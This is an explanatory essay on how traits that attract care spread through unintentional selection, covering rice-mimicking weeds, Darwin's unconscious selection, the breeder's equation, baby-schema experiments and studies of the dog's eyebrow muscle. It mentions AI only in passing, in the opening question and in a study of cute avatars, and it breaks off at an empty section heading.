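# How traits that attract care are selected without intent, in biology, culture and AI

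## How preference can select a trait that nobody intended

Many animals, plants and cultural items do well partly because people or other animals like something about them. Gardeners make room for showier roses, bees return to certain flowers, and people hum catchy tunes. The usual explanation is selection. Individuals that attract more help leave more descendants or copies, so the trait that attracted the help becomes more common without anyone having to plan it. Charles Darwin described this process in farm animals and garden plants in 1859. Richard Dawkins later extended the idea to culture with the meme, a unit of culture that people copy from one another. The question now is whether the same process applies to AI systems that users grow attached to.

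Here, a bearer is the animal, plant, text, product or AI system that has the trait. A chooser is the person or animal that gives or withholds support. Support is anything a chooser gives that helps a bearer last or multiply, such as food, shelter, pollination, copying, money or advocacy.

### A weed that came to look like rice

Farmers selected for a rice-like form of barnyard grass, a weed they never wanted, without meaning to. The common form sprawls along the ground on red stems. The rice-like form grows upright on green stems, and people weeding a paddy tend to miss it. *Hiding in plain sight*, a Washington University in St. Louis report on a 2019 genome study, traces this form to the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago. Farmers there planted and weeded by hand. They pulled up plants that stood out, while plants that happened to look slightly more like rice survived to set seed and pass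 on the likeness. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, says this went on for hundreds of generations. Longjiang Fan, the study's corresponding author, calls it "unintentional selection similar to domestication" in Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019).

The date fits what historians know of the region. The population was growing fast under the Song dynasty, and farmers had a new quick-maturing rice that allowed two harvests a year, so they may well have weeded harder. As a rough comparison, the rice-like form has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice region of the United States, perhaps because farmers there rely on machines instead of hand labour. Olsen offers that explanation as speculation, and it should probably be treated that way, since the two regions differ in many ways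 besides weeding.

A quicker case occurred in India, where farmers planted a purple-leaved rice so that they could spot the green wild rice among it and pull it out. According to the review *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification*, within about 20 years the purple-leaf gene had passed into the weeds so widely that weeding by colour was no longer safe. The farmers meant to get rid of the wild rice, but by pulling out the green plants they favoured wild rice with purple leaves.

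### The mechanism in steps

The same sequence can run with any bearer and any chooser:

1. Bearers vary. Some barnyard grass has greener stems than the rest.
2. Offspring or copies inherit the variation, at least in part.
3. Choosers respond to the variation, whether or not they could say what they are responding to.
4. The response brings support, or spares the bearer some harm.
5. Bearers with more support leave more offspring or copies, and these carry the trait.

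*Teleonomy*, a review of how biologists talk about purpose, shortens Darwin's argument to the claim that selection can produce the appearance of design without a designer where heritable variation affects success in the struggle for life. The longer list is more useful for checking claims, because the process fails if any step is missing. A trait that offspring don't inherit won't spread, however much people adore it. Preference also won't spread an inherited trait if people respond warmly to it but do nothing that helps its bearers multiply.

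### Intent in the bearer and intent in the chooser

The bearer of a trait has intent if it represents how a chooser is likely to respond and acts to produce that response. A salesman does this, but a weed or a flower does not. Dogs are harder to classify, which is one reason the dog's raised eyebrow has drawn so much attention.

Choosers can lack intent in a different sense. A farmer who keeps the animal he likes means to keep it but has no plan for the breed. Darwin built his account of domestic animals on this difference in the first chapter of *The Origin of Species* (1859). In methodical selection, the breeder has a definite goal. Sheep farmers in Saxony put their merinos on a table three times, some months apart, and marked and classed each animal before deciding which ones to breed. In unconscious selection, everybody tries to own and breed from the best animals. A man who keeps pointers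 gets the best dogs he can and then breeds from the best of his own, with no wish or expectation of altering pointers in general. Darwin thought that centuries of this would change a breed as surely as famous breeders had changed their cattle within a lifetime.

Darwin's clearest illustration is the pear. Gardeners of classical times grew the best pear they could find and replaced it when a slightly better one appeared. Judging from Pliny's description, even their best pears seem to have been poor, and none of these gardeners was trying to produce the pears of Victorian England. Darwin gave the fantail pigeon a similar history. It has thirty or even forty tail feathers, where pigeons normally have twelve or fourteen. He guessed that the founding bird had perhaps fourteen, somewhat spread, and that the man who selected it "never dreamed what the descendants of that pigeon would become".

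Darwin's evidence for this was uneven. Much of it was testimony from breeders, and he conceded that nobody can recognise slow change unless someone measured or drew the animals long before. He also repeated a belief that the pointer had changed mainly through crosses with foxhounds, which is a different process from selection by preference.

Darwin's sheep example has a different weakness. Two breeders, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a pure flock from the same Leicester stock for more than fifty years, and the flocks came to look like different varieties although neither man had wanted that. Darwin attributed this to unconscious selection, but some of it could equally have been drift, a change in how common a variant is that comes from chance copying rather than preference. Drift matters most in small groups. If a gene variant makes up half the copies in a flock, chance alone will typically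 shift that share by about 8 percentage points in one generation when 20 animals breed, and by less than 1 point when 2,000 do.

Garden plants provide a better argument. Cabbage varieties differ enormously in their leaves, which people eat, but hardly at all in their flowers. Varieties of heartsease, a kind of pansy, have different flowers but similar leaves. Gooseberry varieties differ in the size, colour and hairiness of their fruit, while their flowers are very similar. In each case, the varieties differ most in the part people chose them for. Selection by preference would produce that pattern, whereas drift would scatter the differences over every part of the plant.

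### The breeder's equation

Geneticists can put numbers on the steps. The standard tool is the breeder's equation, which Jay Lush popularised in 1937:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the animals that become parents minus the average of the whole population before selection. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that is due to inherited differences and so responds to selection. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

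LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives a short derivation. It starts with a plot of the trait in offspring against the average of their two parents, and assumes that the points scatter around a straight line with slope h². If the chosen parents exceed the population average by S, their offspring will on average exceed it by h²S.

Suppose the dogs in a town average 10 brow raises in a two-minute test. People feed and shelter the more expressive ones, so the dogs that breed average 12. If heritability is 0.25, the selection differential S is 12 − 10 = 2, the response R is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the next generation averages 10.5. Three quarters of the parents' advantage disappears because it came from training, mood and other things that puppies don't inherit. If people select only the mothers, and the fathers are random dogs from the town, the response halves to 0.25 brow raises.

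Suppose families adopt the same dogs averaging 12 brow raises, but from a shelter that neuters every animal. The town's puppies come from other dogs that nobody chose for their brows, and those parents average 10. S and R are both zero, and would stay at zero even if the families were ten times as fond of their dogs. Preference can also make the trait slightly rarer. If people neuter their 20 favourites out of 100 dogs averaging 10, and those favourites average 12, the remaining 80 average 9.5. S is then −0.5, and the next generation averages 9.875.

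Breeders run into a milder version of this, which Walsh and Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* corrects by weighting each parent by its number of offspring, so that an animal with none doesn't count. Say one parent scores 14 and has one puppy, while another scores 10 and has nine. Their plain average is 12, which suggests a selection differential of 2. Weighting by puppies lowers the differential to 0.4 and the response from 0.5 to 0.1. The chapter's more general formula, which has no term for how much people like the animals, sets the differential, S, equal to the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, meaning the degree to which animals with more of the trait also leave more offspring.

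Darwin noted that Britain had hardly any distinct cat breeds in his day, although people valued cats highly. He attributed this to cats' habit of wandering at night, which kept owners from controlling which cats mated.

If heritability (h²) is close to zero, the response to selection (R) is also close to zero, however strong the selection (Walsh 2016). But when the other conditions hold, choosiness matters. For a normally distributed trait, a keeper who breeds only from the top 5 per cent gets a selection differential of 2.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.27 for one who breeds from the top quarter.

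The equation assumes that the relation between parents' and offspring's traits is linear and that the average would not change without selection. It predicts change over one generation. It remains fairly reliable for the first few generations but becomes much less so after that, because selection gradually changes the genetic variation it acts on. Texts, toys and tunes have no genes, so h² does not apply to them directly. The nearest equivalent is how faithfully people copy the feature.

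### Reasons that nobody held

No plant or farmer ever intended the weed's green stems to help it escape the weeder, but it is still natural to give escape as the reason for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a reason like this, which no mind ever held, a free-floating rationale.

Dennett's main example was the broken-wing display. When a predator nears the nest, some ground-nesting birds flap about as if injured and draw it away from the chicks. In a 1983 passage that Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, quotes at length, Dennett wrote out what a bird would have to think if it really meant to deceive. It would have to know that the predator is likely to find the chicks, that a chance of catching the parent would distract it, that the predator must believe in that chance, and that a feigned injury would supply the belief. He thought it very unlikely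 that any bird reasons like this. More probably it feels an urge to do the dance. Yet the display's power to fool predators is still why it evolved, since birds that did it lost fewer chicks. So Dennett moved the reason from the individual bird to the history of its lineage. (Some ethologists credit the birds with more. They have argued that certain plovers want to lead the intruder off and act as needed to do it, which would come closer to intent.)

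Benzon accepts nearly all of this but objects to the term "free-floating rationale" because it suggests a thing in the world, when what exists is a pattern of interaction between bird, chicks and predator. In his view, the reason is a concept in the observer's mind that corresponds to that pattern. Dennett replied to critics of this kind that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than numbers or centres of gravity, and asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists.

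Which man is right matters little to anyone studying a particular trait, because both agree about the birds. The idea is useful because one can check whether a rationale is wrong. Dennett's example was the eye spots on moths' wings, which startle or mislead predators that hunt by sight. If that is what the spots are for, moths whose only predators are bats should not have them. Likewise, if the rationale for the rice-like weed is right, that form should do poorly where nobody weeds by hand.

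The language does carry a risk, which Darwin also took. *Natural selection according to Darwin* notes that in the first edition of the *Origin* he habitually wrote as if natural selection were an intelligent agent, scrutinising every slight variation. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, says that selection can only filter. It may preserve a suitable variant that turns up, but nothing ensures that one will. He also thinks that human engineers differ from this only in degree, since some of them are habit-bound and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. Dawkins draws a sharper line. In the account of his views in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, people made the telescope with a purpose in mind, while a blind and automatic process made the eye. Even on Dennett's view, the difference in degree matters, because an engineer, unlike a filter, can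 aim at a response that no existing product has yet drawn.

### Supernormal stimuli

A chooser may respond more strongly to an exaggerated version of a trait than to the natural one. Such an exaggerated signal is called a supernormal stimulus. In the 1930s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen gave dummy eggs to birds that lay small, pale blue eggs speckled with grey. As Deirdre Barrett recounts in The Scientist, the birds preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. Gull chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with white bands than at a parent's bill.

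The likely reason is that the birds' response evolved among real eggs. No nest had ever held a giant polka-dotted egg, so an excessive liking for such eggs did a bird no harm. Barrett extends the argument to people, whose appetites, in her account, evolved on the savannah and now respond to sweets and pornography.

Tinbergen's experiment is evidence about preference, not selection, because plaster eggs leave no descendants. But if the bearers of a trait vary and breed, a preference with no upper limit can keep favouring larger and brighter versions long after the trait has left its original range. The fantail's forty feathers may be an example, though Darwin had a simpler explanation, that people prize any novelty in an animal they own.

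### Who gains

The breeder's equation accounts for offspring but not for anyone's welfare, so the same process can produce both mutual benefit and exploitation. A gardener who propagated a better pear tree got better fruit, and the tree was copied across an orchard. Bees commonly get nectar from the flowers they pollinate. Barnyard grass, however, only reduces the rice farmer's harvest. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes the human in this kind of mimicry as "the predator or dupe". *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives another example, false flax, which has come to match cultivated flax in looks, ripening time and seed size.

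An exploited chooser may fight back, as the Indian farmers did with their purple rice, and the countermeasure then puts new selection on the weed. The bearer of the trait can also lose. Darwin remarked that domestic breeds are adapted to human use or fancy rather than to the animal's own good, and a lineage can multiply while its members are worse off than their wild relatives.

### The samurai crab and the questions it raises

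A trait can look as if human preference selected it when it did not. The grooves and ridges on the back of Japan's samurai crab look like a scowling human face. According to legend, the crabs are the ghosts of the Heike warriors, who died in a sea battle in 1185. The biologist Julian Huxley argued in *Life* magazine in 1952 that the likeness was too detailed to be an accident, and that crabs with a more facelike pattern had escaped being eaten. Carl Sagan used the crabs in *Cosmos* (1980) to illustrate artificial selection. In the popular version of this explanation, fishermen threw back the crabs with faces and ate the others.

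Martin, a crustacean specialist, refuted this story in *The Samurai Crab* (1993). Fishermen do not eat these crabs. At about 31 millimetres across, the crabs are too small to be worth sorting, so fishermen throw them all back, whether or not they have a face, and S in the equation is zero. That alone rules out selection by fishermen, but Martin also explained where the face comes from. The grooves mark internal ridges where the crab's muscles attach, and the raised areas between them make room for its organs. The face is therefore a by-product, a trait that arises through its link to something else under selection. It is also an ancestral trait, inherited from before the selection that was supposed to have produced it. Nearly all members of the crab's family have these markings, including species that live far from Japan, and fossils of the same or closely related crabs predate humans.

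Huxley was an expert, and his mistake is common. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould spent decades warning against it. *More Thumbs Than Rules* summarises his criticism that adaptationists break an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each. The remedy is to ask the same questions about every case, whether the trait belongs to a dog, a flower, a joke or a chatbot.

1. Does the trait raise support? The best evidence is an experiment that changes the trait, leaves everything else alone and records what choosers do. A high rating for charm is weaker, because liking costs nothing.
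2. Does the support raise reproduction or copying? A neutered favourite and a treasured letter that nobody copies both fail here.
3. Do offspring or copies inherit the trait? For animals this means an estimate of heritability, for texts and tunes some record of what survives copying.
4. Is the trait ancestral? Relatives that never met the chooser should lack it, or have less of it.
5. Is it a by-product? Darwin warned about this under the name "correlation of growth": selection on one part of an animal or plant tends to change others.
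6. Could drift have produced it? Chance is a serious rival in small populations, and a poor one when separate lineages under the same preference have all changed in the same direction.
7. Did somebody design it? A breeder with a written standard, or a manufacturer with a sales target, may have aimed at the very response that the trait now draws. The bearer still has no intent in that case, but the chooser or the maker does.

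## Experiments on what people find cute

Research on cuteness goes back to 1943, when the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz listed the infant-like features that he thought prompt people to look after whatever has them, be it a child, a doll or an animal. He called the set the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. He wrote in German, and later researchers have not always cited him correctly. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, translated the passage, which names seven features:

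1. a relatively large, thick head
2. a braincase that dominates the face, with a domed forehead
3. large, deep eyes below the middle of the skull
4. short, thick limbs with large hands and feet
5. a rounded body
6. a soft, elastic surface, like the fat layer of a healthy child
7. round, protruding cheeks

Lorenz later added clumsy movement. Four of these eight features concern the body, its surface or the way it moves, but most later experiments use only faces. Researchers have also added a small nose and mouth, which the cute heads in Lorenz's drawings have but his list does not include.

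Lorenz's famous drawings show four pairs of heads in profile, with the more lovable head on the left: a child and a man, a jerboa and a hare, a Pekingese and a hound, a robin and a golden oriole. Only the first pair compares young with old, which is easy to miss. The others compare adults of different kinds, because Lorenz wanted to contrast cute heads with less cute ones. He held that a young animal is cute only to the extent that it has the listed features. His examples also show that a cute face is weak evidence of how it originated, since people bred the Pekingese, but nobody bred jerboas or robins for the shape of their heads.

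### Altering photographs of babies

Lorenz relied on observation and took no measurements. Later experimenters used line drawings or compared photographs of different babies, who also differ in hair, eye colour and symmetry. In 2009, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues avoided this problem in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* by making a more infantile and a less infantile version of the same baby's face.

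They first measured the width of the face and the relative size of the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth in 40 photographs of babies aged 7 to 13 months, scaled so that every head was the same length. They then made two altered versions of 17 of the photographs. The "high" version had a wide face, a high forehead, big eyes and a small nose and mouth, and the "low" version had the reverse. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average for the 40 babies, a range that covers about 95 per cent of cases when a trait is normally distributed. With heads 500 pixels long, the average face was 317 pixels wide, and altered faces had to be between about 289 and 345. The altered faces therefore stayed within the range of real babies, unlike the supernormal stimuli that Tinbergen gave his birds.

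Students in Philadelphia saw all 51 pictures for four seconds each. One group rated how cute each baby was, from 1 to 5, and another rated how much each baby made them want to take care of it. Glocker and colleagues recruited 122 students but excluded 16, mostly for drug use, so the results come from 62 students who rated cuteness and 44 who rated caretaking.

Men and women both rated the high versions cutest, the unaltered babies second and the low versions last. They differed a little in how much they wanted to care for them. Women wanted to care for the high versions more than for the unaltered babies, while men wanted to care for those two about equally and only for the low versions less.

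The method left out the body. It also left out the cheeks and the curve of the forehead, which the researchers could not measure well from a photograph. The students knew they would see each baby in several versions, which may have drawn their attention to the changes. They rated on a five-point scale how much they would like to look after each baby. This is closer to support than calling a face cute, but they did not have a baby to look after.

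### Brain scans that disagree

The same team then scanned the brains of 16 childless women as they looked at the faces. In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) found that the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in anticipating reward, responded more strongly to the most baby-like versions than to the others. Earlier studies had compared scans of people viewing children's and adults' faces, so they could not separate a response to baby-like features from a response to children in general. The new result looked like the mechanism behind the ratings. The researchers suggested that it could motivate people to care for any baby in their group, related or not.

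A later, similar experiment did not reproduce the stronger reward response to the high versions. Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, tested 23 childless women twice, once after a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin and once after a placebo. These women also rated the high versions cutest, but the researchers found no significant response to the babies in the nucleus accumbens. In the amygdala, which tends to respond to unusual faces, the low versions produced more activity than the high ones.

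Endendijk, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Mothers’ neural responses to infant faces*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 33 mothers. They measured four responses and found that none differed between the more and less cute versions of the faces. They suggested that mothers may find all babies rewarding, cute or not, while childless women respond to the degree of cuteness. That would reconcile their result with Glocker's, but it would not explain the Bos result, because the women in that experiment were also childless.

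There are also more ordinary explanations. Sixteen women is a small sample. Scalp electrodes can miss activity deep in the brain, and each mother provided only about nine usable trials per version. All of the women in the Bos experiment were taking hormonal contraceptives, which might have affected the results, although 11 of Glocker's 16 women were taking them too.

This disagreement matters less for selection than it might seem, because whether a trait helps the animal or thing that has it depends on how people act. If people feed the rounder-faced puppy, the puppy benefits regardless of which part of their brain was active.

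The ratings from these experiments agree much better. They also show, more clearly than the ratings from Glocker's students, that removing baby-like features lowered ratings much more than adding them raised them. In the Bos experiment, the low, unaltered and high versions averaged 1.44, 1.90 and 2.01 on a three-point scale. The mothers' averages, on a scale from 0 to 9, were 4.75, 5.82 and 5.81. Nittono, Ohashi and Komori (2022), in *Creation and Validation of the Japanese Cute Infant Face (JCIF) Dataset*, found the same pattern when they altered faces by equal amounts in both directions.

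A preference of this shape would select against the least baby-like individuals and do little else. Tinbergen's birds, by contrast, preferred ever larger and brighter eggs. Part of people's preference may be a dislike of odd faces, since a separate group judged the low versions in the Bos experiment to be less typical.

### Dogs, cats and cars

Lorenz thought that people also respond to baby-like features in animals, and to some extent they do. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) applied Glocker's method to the faces of adult and young humans, dogs and cats. They showed 50 British children aged 3 to 6 a more and a less baby-like version of each face, side by side. The children looked longer at the more baby-like versions in all three species, but this was mainly due to the adult faces. For babies, puppies and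 kittens, the researchers found no difference in looking time. They acknowledge that baby-faced adults may have held the children's attention because they were unusual.

In a second experiment, 32 other children and 58 students rated pictures one at a time for cuteness from 1 to 5. The high versions, with rounder faces and bigger eyes, scored better overall, but species mattered far more. The students gave adult humans 2.4 in the high version and 2.2 in the low one, and adult dogs 3.6 and 3.5. Kittens scored slightly better in the low version.

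It is also unclear what the altered dogs resembled. Glocker's method takes its idea of an infantile face from human babies. Borgi and colleagues measured 20 unaltered faces of each kind, and the averages show that puppies and kittens share only some of a baby's proportions:

| | Human adult | Human infant | Adult dog | Puppy | Adult cat | Kitten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead length ÷ head length | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
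| Nose length ÷ head length | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Eye width ÷ face width | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The young of all three species have higher foreheads and shorter noses than the adults, but only human infants have relatively wider eyes. Enlarging a dog's eyes therefore makes it more like a human baby without making it more like a puppy. Kawaguchi and Waller accept such changes as a way to study human taste but warn that the altered features may not matter to other dogs.

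There is better evidence that people judge babies and puppies by a common standard. In *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, Golle, Lisibach and colleagues (2013) found that a baby seemed less cute after people had looked at either cute babies or cute puppies. The response also extends to machines. In *Isn’t It Cute*, Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) gave car fronts baby-like features such as enlarged headlights. Judging by their ratings and facial muscle activity, 57 people responded more positively to the altered cars than to the originals.

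Barbary macaques are an exception. In an experiment that Kawaguchi and Waller review, people found these monkeys healthier and more female, but not younger or cuter, when their faces scored higher on the baby-schema measurements.

Smell may matter as well. *The scent of cuteness* describes brain scans of 78 women, whose reward areas responded more strongly to the body odour of babies than to that of children past puberty. This result needs repeating, because scans of responses to faces agree poorly with one another.

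### Young animals that need parents

If infantile features attract care, we might expect young that depend on their parents to have more of them than young that fend for themselves. Daniel Kruger tested this in 2015 with pictures of young birds and reptiles. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, people found the young of species that need parental care more infantile than the young of species that don't, and were keener to interact with them. Kruger took this as evidence that separate lineages had evolved the same features because those features attract care.

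Humans are very unlikely to have selected for the infantile look of these young, since the species included gulls, penguins, crocodiles and lizards, which nobody domesticated. The animals' own parents could have selected for it, but Kruger tested only people, and Kawaguchi and Waller know of no research on whether facial features affect the care that a non-human animal receives. A simpler possibility is that young hatched at an earlier stage of development both need more care and look more infantile. Their look would then be a by-product of early hatching, and parents need not have favoured it.

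Dogs are a better case, because people feed them and decide which ones to keep. Chersini, Hall and Wynne (2018), in *Dog Pups' Attractiveness to Humans Peaks at Weaning Age*, had 51 students rate puppies of different ages, and the ratings peaked near weaning. Mothers stop feeding their pups around then, so human help would be especially valuable, and selection by human care could well produce that timing. But ordinary growth could produce it too. By weaning, a puppy's eyes have opened but its muzzle is not yet full length, and the same is true of a wolf pup. If people also find wolf pups most attractive at that age, dogs probably inherited the timing from their wild ancestors.

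Konno and colleagues (2023), in *Are dark-eyed dogs favoured by humans?*, compared 81 dogs with 22 wolves and found that the dogs had darker irises. People who saw pictures of dogs with dark or light eyes judged the dark-eyed ones friendlier and more immature. This is stronger evidence than the puppy ratings because it pairs a preference with a difference between dogs and their nearest wild relatives. But the preference may not explain the difference. The first dogs may have come from a few wolves that happened to have dark eyes, or people may have selected some other trait that brought dark eyes with it.

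### Touch, names and AI avatars

An object can also seem cuter when someone is holding it. Ohashi and Nittono (2026), in *Beyond the baby schema*, showed 397 people in Japan and the United States photographs of stuffed toys and plain pillows. In some photographs, a person whose face was out of view held the object. In others, the person's hands lay on the table. Participants rated the held objects cuter, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant in the Japanese sample alone.

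The toys, by contrast, scored 2.4 to 2.8 standard deviations higher than the pillows. Ohashi and Nittono attribute this to the baby schema, but that seems to overstate the schema's role, because a stuffed panda also differs from a pillow in having a face and looking like an animal. The touch effect is small, but it makes selection harder to trace. If one person's affection makes a thing more attractive to the next person, the thing can gain support for reasons unrelated to its own features.

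Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, extended the idea to names and AI systems. In their study, 858 Chinese students read about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless a worker in a control room switched it to a track where it would kill one. The students then estimated how likely the worker was to switch it. Adjusted for what the students would have done themselves, the average estimate was 60 per cent for a worker called Liu Guoguo, whose doubled name sounds childlike in Chinese, and 69 per cent for one called Liu Guo. It was 55 per cent for a baby-faced worker and 68 per cent for a mature-faced one. When an AI avatar replaced the worker, the average was 63 per cent for a cute avatar and 72 per cent for a less cute one.

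These experiments measured what people expected of a decision-maker, not whether they wanted to care for it. Students rated the baby-faced worker and the cute avatar as warmer, but warmth cannot explain the results, because students who saw more warmth in a face or avatar thought it more likely to switch the trolley. Zhang and Liu suggest that baby-like cues may make someone seem passive. Each comparison also used only one pair of names, faces or avatars, so some other difference within the pair could be responsible. Avatars can also become cute without any selection among them, because a designer who knows that people like cute faces can draw one.

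### Kawaguchi and Waller's critique

Kawaguchi and Waller first object to how researchers use the term "baby schema". Some use it for a category, babies' faces as opposed to adults' faces. Others, including Glocker, use it for a scale on which any face, even an adult's, can score high or low. Someone who responded strongly to every baby but hardly cared which was cuter would show a large effect in the first sense and little or none in the second. Endendijk and colleagues suspected this of the mothers they studied. Kawaguchi and Waller want researchers to state what they compared, for example infant faces with adult ones.

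They also object that the theory is about evolution, while nearly all the evidence is about people. Lorenz made no firm claim about other animals. The features do seem to be widespread. In all five great ape species that researchers have measured, including humans, infants have rounder faces than adults and relatively bigger eyes set lower in the face. Eyes and brains develop early, so normal growth alone could produce much of this difference, and the features may have existed before any special response to them evolved.

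It is much less clear whether other primates respond as people do. Marmosets will press a lever to see a model of an infant. Chimpanzees and several kinds of monkey look longer at infants than at adults, but bonobos do not. In tests of rapid attention, infant faces drew people's eyes but not those of chimpanzees or Japanese macaques. Chimpanzees tell infants from adults more by the colour of the face than by its shape. Kawaguchi and Waller found no experiment testing whether other species respond to the set of shapes that people find cute.

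They suggest that strong sensitivity to these shapes may be unique to humans, whose babies need an unusual amount of care from parents and others. They call for experiments on more species.

The experiments also leave open whether the human response is innate, as Lorenz believed. Preschool children judge cuteness much as adults do, but they have already had years of toys and picture books. Babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adults than at other babies. One group of researchers found that children aged 7 to 10 preferred infants, while another found this preference only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. Whether people inherit or learn the response may not matter much for selection on a dog or a toy, as long as enough people keep responding in the same way.

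### From ratings to descendants

Ratings show which faces people prefer, but they aren't enough to show that this preference changed a lineage, because that also depends on support, reproduction and inheritance.

Kawaguchi and Waller cite findings that mothers were more affectionate and playful with more attractive babies, and that premature babies did better when nurses had rated them as more attractive. Both findings are correlations, and healthy babies may both look more attractive and do better. Ratings can also be a poor guide to behaviour. When Endendijk and colleagues watched mothers share a picture book with their own children, the mothers whose ratings depended most on cuteness were neither more nor less sensitive than the rest. This was a mild test, since the children were aged 2 to 6 and not in distress.

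Kawaguchi and Waller cite an estimate that about a quarter of infants died before their first birthday at points between 500 BC and 1950, so even a slight bias in care could have affected which babies survived. But the face experiments did not follow babies to adulthood or estimate how heritable a cute face is.

The evidence on dogs has the same gap, because the students who rated puppies did not choose which dogs bred. Their ratings therefore provide neither the selection differential nor the heritability required by the breeder's equation. Shelter records are closer to what is needed because they show which dogs people adopted, and researchers have used them to study the inner brow raise.

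## The dog's eyebrow muscle: dissections, films and shelter records

When a dog makes "puppy eyes", a small muscle lifts the inner end of its eyebrow, which makes the eye look taller and larger. Anatomists call the muscle the levator anguli oculi medialis, or LAOM. Researchers who score dogs' faces from film use DogFACS, a system that lists each visible facial movement and the muscle behind it. Its code for this eyebrow movement is AU101.

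Between 2013 and 2019, a group centred on the University of Portsmouth argued that people had favoured dogs that made this movement, and that their preference had changed the dog's face. The argument contains four claims, which need different evidence:

1. People like the expression.
2. Dogs that make it find homes sooner.
3. Selection by people kept the trait in dogs or strengthened it.
4. Selection by people created the trait.

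Later dissections have all but refuted the claim that people created it. The other three are still uncertain, to different degrees.

### Rehoming times at four shelters

Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, studied dogs at four English rehoming shelters. To limit differences between breeds, they analysed only the most common group, bull breeds such as Staffordshire bull terriers and mastiffs. An unfamiliar experimenter walked up to each dog's kennel and stood with one hand held out, and the team filmed the dog for two minutes. They counted its facial movements and timed how long it wagged its tail and how long it stayed at the front of the kennel. Then they recorded how many days the dog took to leave the shelter.

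They started with 29 dogs and dropped two that had stayed unusually long, 82 and 87 days. Among the remaining 27, dogs that raised their inner brows more often left sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.50 between brow raises and days. The team fitted a curve to the data:

days in shelter = 114.12 × (brow raises)^−0.515

The curve predicts a stay of about 50 days for a dog that raises its brows 5 times in two minutes, 35 days for 10 raises and 28 days for 15, so each extra raise shortens the predicted stay by less. It is a poor guide at the low end, where it predicts 114 days for a single raise, longer than the stays of the two dogs that the team excluded as outliers.

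By contrast, dogs that wagged their tails for longer took longer to find a home, with a correlation of 0.42, although most people think of wagging as friendly. Dogs that spent more time at the front of the kennel left somewhat sooner. But when the team plotted both behaviours against days in the shelter, they saw little or no clear relationship.

None of these results remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The team tested 12 variables, and 12 independent tests on random data have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowers it to about 0.004, and the brow raise had a p-value of 0.008. Waller and colleagues point this out and call the findings exploratory. The fitted curve has a smaller p-value, but they chose its shape after looking at the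 plots.

Even so, the study measured adoption, which requires a commitment of time and money that cuteness ratings do not. It shows less clearly what the adopters were responding to. Waller and colleagues favoured the baby schema, since the raised brow makes the eyes look bigger. They also considered sadness, because people raise their inner brows when sad, and the white of the eye, which the movement exposes. Any of these could produce the same selection on dogs.

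### Dissections and films of dogs and wolves

If human preference changed the dog's face, dogs' faces should differ from those of their wild ancestors. In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) used modern grey wolves as a substitute for those ancestors. They dissected the heads of four wolves and six dogs: a Labrador, a bloodhound, a Chihuahua, a German shepherd, a Siberian husky and a mongrel.

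The facial muscles of the dogs and wolves were much the same except around the eye. Where dogs have the LAOM, the wolves had only a few muscle fibres amid a lot of connective tissue, and sometimes a tendon that merged with the ring-shaped muscle that closes the eye. The retractor anguli oculi lateralis (RAOL), which pulls the outer corner of the eye towards the ear, was also thinner in the wolves, and one wolf lacked it.

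The article is inconsistent about whether all the dogs had the LAOM. The abstract describes the muscle as "uniformly present" in them, but according to a note to the table of muscles, the team could not find it in the husky. According to the main text, the husky lacked a different muscle, the RAOL. If the note is right, five of the six dogs had the LAOM, and the exception was from a breed genetically closer to wolves than most.

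The wolves may not have been uniform either. *Variation of Facial Musculature between Wolves and Domestic Dogs* (Burrows, Diogo and colleagues, 2017), an earlier conference abstract by four members of the team, reported that both eye muscles varied in presence and size among the wolves. Its sample had the same numbers of dogs and grey wolves as the later study, plus one red wolf, which could account for some of that variation.

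To compare behaviour, Kaminski and colleagues filmed 27 dogs in British shelters and nine wolves in two animal parks, each for about two minutes while a stranger stood in front of it. The dogs raised their inner brows a median of 10 times and the wolves twice. The team also graded each raise from A, the weakest, to E, the strongest. The two species did not differ significantly in the weakest raises, but only dogs produced grades D and E.

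Kaminski and colleagues concluded that people had, perhaps unconsciously, taken better care of dogs that made the movement. They suggested that, besides making dogs resemble infants or sad people, the movement may have made them seem to be taking part in a conversation, because humans move their eyebrows to stress words when they speak.

One weakness of the study is that it used North American wolves, although dogs descend from Eurasian ones. The four wolves that the team dissected came from Alaska and Michigan, and the nine that they filmed belonged to North American subspecies, though they lived in English and German parks. Four heads from another continent are weak evidence of what the dog's ancestor looked like.

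### Eye contact and oxytocin

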